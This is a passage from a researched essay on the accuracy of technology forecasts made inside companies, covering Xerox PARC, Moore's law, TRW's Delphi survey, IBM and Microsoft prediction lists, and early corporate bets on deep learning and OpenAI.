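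Lampson made the boldest forecast, in a 1972 *Guest Editorial* for a programming journal. He described a powerful computer with a full-page screen that would cost about $500 to manufacture, and thought engineers could "probably" build it in five years and "certainly in ten". The $3,500 he later gave for a 1984 machine is a retail price, not a manufacturing cost, but it suggests he was several years too early. His forecast of demand was very good for 1972. He wrote that almost everyone who used a pencil would use a computer, and that people would buy programs much as they bought books and magazines.

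PARC's head, George Pake, told BusinessWeek in June 1975 that there was "absolutely no question" that a revolution in the office would come within 20 years. He expected to have a screen and keyboard on his desk in 1995. The Death of the Copier's *The Office of the Future* (2008) reproduces the interview. His staff already had screens and keyboards on their desks, so he was predicting only that other people would want them too. Outsiders' forecasts of who would profit were less accurate. In the same article, the president of Inforex, another equipment company, said that IBM and Xerox would dictate the future because of their marketing power, according to Business Insider's *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought*.

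PARC's researchers built what they needed themselves, so they could also miss what other people, such as accountants, needed. Lampson admits that the lab "simply overlooked" spreadsheets, probably because researchers had almost no use for them beyond an annual budget. Spreadsheets gave many businesses their first reason to buy a personal computer.

The lab also misjudged its rivals. Tesler recalled warning Taylor around 1980 that Apple had good engineers too. When Taylor told him to hire them, Tesler replied that there were hundreds, all over the place. PARC had started with a powerful machine and waited for its price to fall, while hobbyists and small companies already had customers for cheap machines that would become more powerful later.

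### Did Xerox fumble?

The usual charge against Xerox takes its name from Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander's book *Fumbling the Future*. One version, in strategy+business' *Putting Ideas to Work*, is that Xerox decided it was a copier company, abandoned the Alto while defending its main business against Japanese competitors, and left others to build the personal computer industry.

There is good evidence for part of the claim that Xerox wasted what it knew. Kay told IEEE Spectrum that Xerox turned down a mass-production version of the Alto on 18 August 1976. Until that year Xerox had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products. Tesler spent a year carrying a portable computer, the Notetaker, from one Xerox executive to another. The executives talked of buying 20,000 but never managed to hold a meeting. But most of these witnesses had left Xerox by 1985, and some were working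 for its competitors. Kay himself said that Xerox had promised ten years of funding and had never promised to make products.

Xerox sensibly refused to sell a $40,000 personal computer in 1974. It later brought the technology to market with the Star in 1981, two years before Apple's Lisa.

The Star's problem was how Xerox sold it. A workstation cost $16,995 and worked only with Xerox equipment and software, and Xerox used a direct sales force to sell it to large corporations.

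The laser printer is the best evidence that Xerox did not waste PARC's work, although the company nearly missed that too. In 1972 Xerox declined to bid on a government laboratory's order for five of the printers because it might have lost $150,000 on repairs. In 1974 a committee was leaning towards a rival design built around a cathode ray tube. Goldman, the head of research, flew two vice presidents to California overnight to see the laser printer work, and the committee chose the laser. Starkweather had written in 1971 that a tube could show about 3 million dots, while a good page needed 10 million. Xerox began selling the printer in 1977. IEEE Spectrum reported that its profits repaid the cost of PARC's first decade "with interest", but gave no figures for the profits or the cost.

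### The copier as a filter

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, explain why Xerox handled the printer and the computer so differently. They start with the Model 914 copier of 1959, which cost about $2,000 to make when a typical office copier sold for $300. Consultants working for IBM assumed that customers would have to buy it outright and concluded that it had "no future" in the office market. Xerox leased it instead, for $95 a month plus four cents for each copy after the first 2,000 each month. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day, so one machine would bring in roughly $1,600 in a month with 20 working days.

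Managers who had grown rich this way learned to judge a product by how many pages it would print. Laser printers easily met that standard, but computer networks and slow, cheap copiers did not. Xerox's neglect of such copiers left that market open to Japanese manufacturers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that a successful business model leads managers to overlook uses of a technology that would make money in some other way.

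Their evidence comes from Chesbrough's survey of 35 companies that left Xerox's research centres over the 20 years from 1979. Each company had to be a new legal entity, use technology that a Xerox centre had worked on for at least a year, and employ at least one researcher who had left Xerox with that technology. These rules make performance easier to measure, but they exclude ideas that went to established companies, such as those Charles Simonyi took to Microsoft. Lampson traces Microsoft Word to the Alto's text editor.

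Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe six of the 35. Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of Ethernet, founded 3Com in 1979 and planned to sell through his own sales force. He switched to independent dealers, and the company did best selling cards that connected IBM personal computers, which did not exist when he left PARC. John Warnock and Charles Geschke left to found Adobe after arguing for a year that Xerox should open its page-description software to everyone. They planned to sell complete publishing systems, but Steve Jobs persuaded them to license him the software alone. SynOptics gave up its plan for fibre-optic networks and made Ethernet run on copper wiring that IBM's customers already had.

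Metaphor, which made database tools, kept to the Xerox pattern of complete systems and direct sales. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in. Metaphor's co-founder David Liddle said the company had no choice, because in 1982 there were no standards or packaged software to build on. LiveWorks, which made electronic whiteboards, also mostly kept to this pattern, and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars. Documentum is a partial exception. It succeeded while selling largely through Xerox's sales force, but its software ran on equipment customers already owned.

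These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's argument, and the paper states that they are not representative. Six companies cannot show how often changing the business model rescues a venture, or how many ventures changed theirs and still failed.

### Could Xerox have had the money?

In June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion and Adobe at more than $15 billion, against roughly $13 billion for Xerox. The comparison favours the two companies that came out of PARC, because technology shares were near their peak, Xerox was in trouble, and 3Com still owned most of Palm, a maker of pocket organisers that had nothing to do with PARC.

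Xerox also probably couldn't have earned these sums by keeping the technology. It licensed Ethernet to Metcalfe for only $1,000 because it wanted other manufacturers to adopt the standard, so that its printers would work with their computers. If it had kept Ethernet to itself, a large market might never have developed. Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, told Warnock and Geschke that he couldn't see how Xerox would profit from giving its font technology away. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that he may have been right about Xerox. Most of the value came from products and customers that the founders discovered after they left.

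Xerox could have kept shares, though. It owned more than 30 per cent of Documentum when that company went public in 1996, and made a large return. A 10 per cent stake in Adobe would have been worth $1.5 billion in 2000. But Xerox also tended to involve itself in managing the companies it owned shares in. *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) found that, across all 35 companies, those in which Xerox began with a larger stake did worse, as did those with a Xerox insider as chief executive. Companies with more venture capitalists on their boards did better. Venture capitalists may have picked the more promising companies, but Chesbrough's interviews suggested that Xerox's practices also kept its ventures looking for customers close to the copier business. In 1996 Xerox set up a new division for such ventures, and typically kept 80 per cent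 of their stock.

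## How accurate are dated forecasts made inside companies?

In April 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* published a forecast by Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. At the time, the cost per component was lowest with about 50 components on a chip. Moore predicted that by 1975 it would be lowest with 65,000. People in industrial labs seldom gave both a figure and a year, though Exxon's scientists did in their climate projections. Moore also checked his forecast in 1975.

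### Moore's line

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and the packaging. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and past a certain size the cost of discarded chips outweighs the saving. So at any time, some number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore plotted this number at five points between 1959 and 1964 in an internal Fairchild paper and drew a line through them. The number had roughly doubled every year. Continuing that rate from a single transistor in 1959 gives 65,536 components in 1975, after sixteen doublings.

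He then checked whether so many would fit. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million per square inch. At that density, 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were already an inch or more across. He thought the heat would be manageable and that better yields required engineering but no new science. He was less sure of the ten-year figure than of the next few years, but saw no reason for the rate to change.

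By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year, and his data point for 1975 was a memory chip that held 16,384 bits. The comparison slightly favored his 1965 forecast, because he had predicted the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on sale. The memory chip also matches his forecast of 65,000 components only if each bit counts as about four components. Even at one component per bit, the industry was only two years behind his forecast.

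He also worked out where the growth had come from. Since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had allowed components to be packed about 32 times more densely, which together account for a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mostly wasting less of the surface. The new memory chip wasted almost none, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from better design. He predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and that chips would still reach several million components within ten years. Million-bit memory chips, with a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, arrived in the mid-1980s. This forecast is more impressive than his first because he explained why part of the trend had to stop.

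Some people think the industry made Moore's forecast come true by planning around it. The engineering society IEEE called the forecast a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in its introduction to a 2006 reprint of Moore's article. Dan Luu, a software engineer, recalls that an international industry roadmap set out the expected pace of progress and that chip companies then raced to beat it. The forecast works as a schedule because, once suppliers and customers all plan for the same date, a company that falls behind loses business.

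But the industry drew up its roadmaps only in the 1990s, so they cannot explain Moore's success between 1965 and 1975. He could help fulfil his forecast at Fairchild and Intel, but he did not control their rivals. A schedule also works only if the physics allows it. Luu remembers that while the companies were still beating their roadmap, engineers widely expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and lecturers discussed this with undergraduates. Planning probably made the doubling steadier and longer-lasting, but it can't have created the room for improvement that Moore measured in 1965.

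### TRW asks its own engineers

Moore could extend a series of measurements. Most technologies have no such series, so a company that wants dates has to ask people for their opinions. TRW, which made car parts, electronics and spacecraft, did this in 1966. Harper North, who ran the survey with his assistant Don Pyke, described it at a symposium the following year. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* contains the proceedings.

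North borrowed the Delphi method from the RAND Corporation. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of everyone's answers, and the experts revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop the most talkative person from deciding the result. RAND's Norman Dalkey told the same symposium that when he tried the method on questions with known answers, the group's middle estimate usually moved towards the truth. He could say only that opinions converged when the questions were long-range forecasts.

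A panel of 27 engineers and scientists at TRW listed technical events that might affect the company's products between 1966 and 1985. They gave each event a date by which they thought it had a 50 per cent chance of having happened. The resulting 50-page booklet covered 401 events, and staff asked for more than 400 copies.

North was frank about its faults. The panel covered microelectronics and car technology only thinly, although TRW sold both. It dated some events earlier than their prerequisites. In the second round, North showed panellists the dates already proposed, and many simply agreed with them, which he put down to laziness. Panellists were also free to consult colleagues, and he had given them the results of an earlier RAND study, so a consensus among the 27 was much weaker evidence than 27 independent opinions. When *Business Week* reported that such forecasting was part of TRW's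 long-range planning, the company's planners had made no formal use of the booklet.

North described two of the forecasts in detail. The panel expected film-makers to be using lasers to produce three-dimensional colour films by about 1972, and battery-powered vehicles to be in common use by 1980. The films never became a business, and electric cars took about 40 years longer than the panel expected. North had chosen both as examples for planning, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the other 399 were.

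The earlier RAND study is a better guide to how such surveys perform, because Mullins (2018) graded its forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out and still count. Only about one in six of the RAND forecasts that Mullins could check succeeded.

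For a second survey, North planned to ask each panellist for the dates by which they thought an event had a 20, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. Such answers can be checked for calibration.

### Lists for the public

From 2006 IBM published a yearly list called "5 in 5", which named five technologies its researchers expected to change people's lives within five years. Its reviews were short and good-humoured. In 2013 KSL, a Utah news site, looked back at one list and joked that it was an impressive record for a band of fortune tellers. KSL credited IBM with predicting digital shopping coupons. IBM had also predicted that cameras and microphones would record people's conversations and later remind them of what they had discussed. KSL wrote that people did record everything by then, as IBM had predicted, but rarely for anything so useful.

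ITBusiness.ca, a Canadian trade site, listed what IBM expected within five years of 2011, including conversations with three-dimensional holograms of friends and batteries that recharge with a shake. Neither was part of ordinary life by 2016. Companies seldom grade their own technology predictions, but the IEEE Computer Society (2016) did so at the end of the year and gave itself a B+.

In December 2016 Microsoft asked 17 researchers to predict the key advance in their fields in 2017 and in 2027. All 17 were women, and Microsoft published the list for Computer Science Education Week to give girls role models in computing. Darrow (2016) noted in the *Fortune* article *Microsoft Researchers Predict What's Coming in AI for the Next Decade* that Microsoft had taken the idea from IBM and used such lists to show off its researchers. Researchers writing for outreach and publicity have good reason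 to be hopeful but little reason to make their forecasts precise.

Even so, the list has dates, and the researchers could not have known the results. A claim is gradable here if a reader in 2016 could have said what would prove it false. Where a researcher made several claims for the same year, only the boldest counts. "Not yet" means the claim was still false in early December 2026 but could still come true, since 2027 has not begun.

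| Field | Claim for 2017 | Grade | Claim for 2027 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and language | Systems handle speakers who mix languages | Too early | AI reasons, converses and persuades almost effortlessly | True |
| Machine learning | A more principled understanding of deep learning | Vague | Fairer and more robust algorithms | Vague |
| Search | Deep learning keeps improving results | Vague | The search box disappears | Not yet |
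| Biological computation | A theory of how cells process information | Vague | New industries based on programming cells | Vague |
| Virtual reality | Devices with better body tracking | Right | Virtual reality for several senses is everywhere | Not yet |
| Social science | New ways to measure "filter bubbles" | Vague | Nearly 30% of US adults do gig work | Unclear |
| Artificial intelligence | Computer games take centre stage | Vague | Discussion of how to make AI benefit society | Vague |
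| Economics | Theories of poor choices in complex situations | Vague | Most people contribute through their data, not their work | Not yet |
| Cryptography | Hospitals compute on encrypted patient data | Too early | A quantum computer breaks weak encryption | Not yet |
| Programming | Exciting uses of probabilistic programming | Vague | Most software engineers are skilled in it | Not yet |
| Accessibility | People with visual disabilities lead in using digital assistants | Vague | All children have suitable tools for learning to code | Not yet |
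| Security | Secure hardware inspires new applications | Vague | Organisations use personal data only in encrypted form | Not yet |
| Mobile computing | Fewer people install apps | Wrong | Systems that "truly understand us" | Vague |
| Farming and environment | Early work on networked farm sensors | Right | Farmers keep yields healthy despite drought and disaster | Not yet |
| Hardware | Special-purpose chips, mostly reprogrammable, spread in the cloud | Partly right | Quantum computers and DNA storage "may" be on sale | Vague |
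| Computer vision | Object recognition approaches human ability | Right | Computers that can see are everywhere | True |
| Data analysis | Software finds and suggests insights | Right | People explore data about their lives in plain language | True |

Eight of the claims for 2017 can be graded. Four were right, one was partly right, and three were wrong or too early. All four correct claims predicted extensions of work already well under way. The hope for a better understanding of deep learning was much older than the list, since Larry Jackel of Bell Labs had bet a dinner on a theory of neural networks and lost in 2000.

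Of the 12 gradable claims for 2027, three have come true, eight have not, and one is unclear. The best came from Kalika Bali, who expected AI systems to reason and communicate with people relatively effortlessly, and to negotiate, debate and persuade. Large language models now do all of this. Bali was less accurate about how it would happen, because she expected explicit models of social context and language use to play a big role, whereas large language models learn from huge quantities of text.

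In 2016, Susan Dumais predicted that the search box would disappear. People now search with pictures and sound, as she expected, but they still use the search box, and they also type questions into chatbots. Darrow pointed out at the time that Siri and its rivals already answered spoken questions, so the accurate part of her forecast was not new.

Kathryn McKinley predicted that by 2027 most software engineers would be comfortable with programming systems that reason about estimates and build statistical models. This is called probabilistic programming, and it lets a program handle uncertain quantities directly instead of treating each one as a single number. Most engineers have not learned it. Many now work with AI coding assistants, which are statistical models, but using such a model takes very different skills from building one, which is what McKinley described.

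Kristin Lauter expected a quantum computer that could break at least "low-strength" encryption. Publicly known quantum computers have broken only toy examples, with keys far too short for real use. "Low-strength" was also a loose standard, because ordinary computers had already broken weak keys before 2016. Lauter was more accurate in predicting that researchers would attack the first proposals for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and would produce a second wave of proposals. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for a new American standard.

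Mary Gray gave the only percentage on the list, but her forecast is still hard to grade. Surveys differ widely in whom they count as gig workers, and she also specified that the workers would be delivering goods and services driven by AI.

All three claims that have come true were about what AI would be able to do. Most of the eight that missed would have required millions of people, or whole industries, to change their habits. Words like "all", "only" and "most" made several of these claims possible to grade but very unlikely to come true within ten years. Three out of 12 would be an unfair measure of the accuracy of Microsoft's researchers, because nobody asked them for probabilities and cautious answers would have made the article less interesting.

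An earlier list, Microsoft's *From AI and data science to cryptography*, came out in December 2015, and its ten-year forecasts are for 2026. Li Deng correctly expected deep learning to match or exceed people in several major areas of speech and vision, and ordinary people to use AI every day. Chris Bishop's forecast of human-quality translation among all European languages has come close for the larger ones. Jasmin Fisher wrote that cancer would be "a solved problem", which it plainly is not. For 2016 itself, Krysta Svore predicted a demonstration of a topological qubit, the unusual building block on which Microsoft's plan for a quantum computer depended. In 2025 physicists were still disputing the company's evidence for one. Bill Buxton, who studied how people use computers, admitted that he was tempted to repeat his 2016 forecast for 2026.

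### What Microsoft's leaders wrote to each other

Executives have less reason to sound hopeful in a memo to colleagues than in public. An antitrust case against Microsoft made public several of its internal memos from the 1990s, and Luu compared them with predictions by well-known futurists. Among the futurists whose predictions were specific enough to score, the most accurate got 10 per cent right, and Ray Kurzweil, known for extrapolating exponential growth, got 7 per cent. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon, got about half of his predictions right.

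Luu could not score the Microsoft memos the same way, because Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and their colleagues rarely said when anything would happen. Yet Luu rated their general picture about as accurate as Yegge's, and more impressive because it was more ambitious. They expected the web browser to become a platform on which other companies would build software, as those companies already did on Windows. They also thought this platform would matter more than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented it, and they foresaw how Microsoft might fail to control the internet.

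Luu's explanation is that these executives understood the technology in detail, argued about it with others who did too, and had a lot of information coming into the company. They also examined their own mistakes, such as failing to see that poor compatibility with older software would make two major products fail. Luu joined Google in 2013 and found that its internal data clearly showed the growing importance of mobile phones, which many outside companies underestimated for years.

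Luu recognises that good information cannot be the whole explanation. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as Microsoft's chief executive, had equally good information when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

The sample may also be biased. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well, and says this may have introduced biases. The court case probably added another. The government argued that Microsoft had seen the browser as a threat to Windows and had acted illegally to stop it. The government's lawyers therefore had more reason to find and publish memos in which executives saw the threat clearly than memos in which they missed something.

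### Estimates for single projects

Companies routinely make dated, numerical forecasts when they decide which research to fund. They estimate what a project will cost, how long it will take and whether it will work, and within a few years they can compare the estimates with the results. In the 1960s researchers proposed dozens of formulas for choosing projects based on such estimates, but companies hardly used the formulas.

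The economist Edwin Mansfield did much of the early work on how accurate companies' estimates were. In *The Evaluation of Industrial Research and Development Projects* (1980), he set out to measure the estimates' biases and to find out how much American companies used formal methods. *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, a study of several industrial projects, points out that a formula that ranks projects by expected profit is only as good as the cost and revenue estimates that go into it. The limited evidence suggested that the cost estimates in particular were "extremely inaccurate".

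The consulting firm McKinsey reports more recent figures in *R&D that's on time and on budget?*. A group of software projects for automating factories overran their budgets by more than 10 per cent on average, and about a fifth overran by more than 50 per cent. If the average was only a little above 10 per cent, the other projects must have come in close to budget on average. McKinsey blames managers and engineers for underestimating how complex a project is. It was promoting predictive software as the remedy, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious.

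Managers have a reason to give low project estimates, because a low estimate is more likely to get the money, just as a researcher at IBM in the 1990s needed a good story about future profits. This can distort estimates that ought to be the easiest forecasts for a company to get right, since the period is short and the people making them know the work and have usually seen similar projects. Forecasters with no project to fund do not seem to be biased in one direction. Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that predictions of when a technology would arrive were as likely to be too late as too early.

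### How everyone else did

The best-known comparison outside industry is a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, considered very likely by 2000. They published it in 1967, the year after TRW's survey. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had the list regraded. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. An item counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

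About 45 per cent of the items passed. The judges rated the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to the home among the best, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than about half were.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true, although he considers a milder reading. If they gave every item a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent happened, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item a 50 per cent chance.

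Albright attributes the forecasts' success in computing to trends that were already visible in 1967. Components were getting better and cheaper every year, which made new uses affordable, and those uses brought in more people who improved the technology further. Steven Schnaars, whose book *Megamistakes* surveyed dozens of forecasting studies, including TRW's, came to a similar view. In passages reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, he calls most growth forecasts for technological products "grossly optimistic" and says computers were the one consistent exception. He thought accuracy depended less on how fast a technology changed than on whether it kept changing in the same direction.

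A forecast of fax machine sales, made without such a trend, was too optimistic. In 1968, businesses had about 4,000 fax machines in use for correspondence. Several companies joined Xerox in the market that year, and one executive predicted sales of 500,000 machines within a few years. But the machines stayed slow and expensive for much longer than that, and sales reached nearly 300,000 a year only in 1987, after prices had fallen and performance had improved.

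Studies of larger samples also favour extending measured trends. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the length of the forecast significantly affected accuracy. Shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Expert panels had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This fits the record at Bell Labs, where researchers were usually right that something could be done but much less reliable about dates.

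Mullins's 2018 follow-up study looked at forecasts of ten years or more on subjects from technology to population. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert forecasts 16 per cent. Beyond ten years, the length of the forecast made no clear difference. The gap between methods may be due to a single source, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND study that inspired TRW's survey. That study may have been unusually bad, or its questions unusually hard. Mullins also gave Kahn and Wiener 12 successes out of 32, using a different set of items and a stricter rule than Albright.

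In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a later review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that all the systematic studies of this kind had serious limitations. One limitation, which he had noted in Albright's study, is that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Without that baseline, it is impossible to say which of the correct forecasts were surprising.

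Kahn and Wiener's forecasts can serve as a rough baseline for the labs. The two worked at a think tank, with no special access to any company's research, and about four in five of their forecasts on computing and communications were right. If a computer company's researchers had done equally well over the same period, they would have shown only that they could follow a trend that was already public.

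## Did Microsoft and Google foresee deep learning and large language models?

In 2008, informed opinion was against neural networks. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a Princeton computer science course that autumn made them look like a backwater, and many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, the method Vapnik had backed in his bet at Bell Labs. Microsoft and Google both put money into neural networks at that point, against expert opinion, and they deserve credit for having been right. They were much less sure what to do about large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text.

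### Speech, cats and chips

In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto trained a neural network to recognise speech. The group used graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips made for video games and can do many calculations at once. The quality of the results surprised Hinton. Li Deng of Microsoft Research began working with him that year, and Hinton's student George Dahl later joined the project as an intern. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network got 18.5 per cent of words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, compared with 27.4 per cent for a conventional system.

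This was an early and correct bet, but it needed only a few people, and Microsoft already had a use for better speech recognition in its voice search. By 2012 Google and IBM had similar results.

Jeff Dean started a neural network project at Google in 2011, in a division run by co-founder Sergey Brin. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a talk at Stanford, Brin recalled telling Dean to do whatever he wanted, and saying "cool" when he heard that the software could tell cats from dogs. Brin trusted Dean's forecast rather than making one himself.

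In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a competition to label photographs. It reached 85 per cent accuracy, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Within months Google bought their company for $44 million. Microsoft, Baidu and a London start-up called DeepMind had also bid, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, so by then several companies saw the value of neural networks.

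Google's decision to design its own chips for neural networks, which Brin dates to about 2013, is better evidence of foresight. A custom chip takes years to develop and is worth building only if the company ends up running an enormous number of neural networks. By July 2017, Sutskever, who had left Google to help found the rival lab OpenAI, estimated that Dean's group had about 100,000 GPUs, compared with OpenAI's 600.

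### What the transformer changed

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced a type of neural network called the transformer. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they read a passage one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. According to freeCodeCamp, these networks had lost information from the beginning of a long passage by the time they reached the end, and because each step had to wait for the one before, a GPU could not work on many words at once. A transformer compares every word directly with the other words in the passage and calculates how much each should affect the interpretation of the others. During training it can make these comparisons in parallel, so researchers could train much larger models on much more text in the same time.

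According to NVIDIA, the eight researchers who designed the transformer at Google wanted to get past the limits of recurrent networks. Their immediate goal was better translation, and they trained their best model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. In "Attention Is All You Need", they proposed using the design for images, sound and video, but did not predict chatbots.

Brin told the Stanford audience that Google "didn't take it all that seriously" and did not put enough computing power into larger versions. He was speaking eight years later, when the transformer's importance was clear, so hindsight may have made the company's response seem slower than it was. An email from June 2019 suggests that Google took transformers seriously in some ways. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his boss that models like BERT, a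 transformer Google had released in 2018, had raised Google Search's score on one question-answering measure by ten points. He also thought Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". Scott was writing privately about a competitor, so he had no reason to flatter it.

Google was therefore quick to use transformers in products people already used, but it underinvested in much larger models, for which the main product did not exist yet.

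### Microsoft turns down Dota

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit lab co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, with Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Within hours of the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" His message is one of more than 200 documents that GeekWire read from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire calls the exhibits a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its charitable mission, so they had more reason to look for emails about money and control than for technical opinions. Other Microsoft staff may have judged OpenAI's research better or worse in emails that neither side needed.

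In 2016 Microsoft sold OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up the computing in half that time.

Much of that computing went into Dota 2, a video game usually played by two teams of five. In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version, and Altman asked Microsoft to support an attempt at the full game. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes his estimate that this would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. He thought the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, was willing to treat a small loss as a marketing expense, but he called the deal a non-starter when his team calculated that it would lose about $150 million.

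Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology in exchange for more support and suggested a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox business. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35 million to $50 million. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud.

Nadella raised the subject again in January 2018. Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than anyone at Microsoft or among its partners. But in a passage quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), he also wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how that would help Microsoft.

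His colleagues were more doubtful. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Scott was "highly skeptical" that one was imminent and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that the Dota project existed to show how AI could crush humans, because Musk wanted people to worry about AI. Horvitz had suggested working together on AI that extends people's abilities, but sensed little interest.

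Shum and Scott were right that AGI was not about to arrive. But OpenAI could be valuable to Microsoft without achieving AGI, and in the published emails only Zander took that possibility seriously. His worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". Nobody mentions language models in the published emails from this debate.

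### What OpenAI expected of itself

OpenAI's leaders did not expect much from language models either. In December 2024, the company published some of its founders' emails in response to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024). It chose them to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, so the technical forecasts in them are mostly incidental, and several are embarrassing.

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than good ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he argued that neural networks had always been the right approach and had only needed modern hardware. Hinton later gave a similar explanation of why both men at Bell Labs had been wrong.

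Sutskever was right early about computing power, but he expected the breakthrough to come from self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other in a simulated world. In January 2018, Greg Brockman, another founder, also called self-play a credible path, citing Dota and DeepMind's Go-playing program as evidence. Sutskever's emails from June and July 2017 contain some unusually specific forecasts.

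| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solves one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | A month late |
| OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Still unsolved |
| Its robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 | Solved a cube in October 2019 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not yet |
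| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Years late |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | Years late |
| Convincing chatbots exist | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| Deep learning hardware speeds up tenfold every year | 2021–22 | Far too high |

Only one of the eight forecasts came true on time. Nvidia's best chips became about ten times faster over the following five years, whereas the rate Sutskever forecast would have made them at least 10,000 times faster in four. Shum's brief scepticism was more accurate about dates than the forecasts of the people doing the work. But OpenAI had bought computers and built software for very large experiments, and it could use both for language as easily as for games.

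OpenAI turned to language gradually. Its first transformer trained to predict text, GPT, came out in June 2018. In a progress report to Musk that December, Altman began with Dota and the robot hand. He then wrote that language was improving fast and that he hoped to have short stories and a good dialogue program the following year.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, wrote on 26 December that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability that OpenAI would be relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

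This forecast is hard to mark wrong because it applied only if OpenAI's resources did not change dramatically, and they did when Microsoft invested seven months later. Musk was right that competing with Google would eventually take billions a year, but OpenAI did not need that much immediately. Before ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft had committed $1 billion in 2019 and up to $2 billion in 2021. Musk also had a motive to be pessimistic, because he had proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla.

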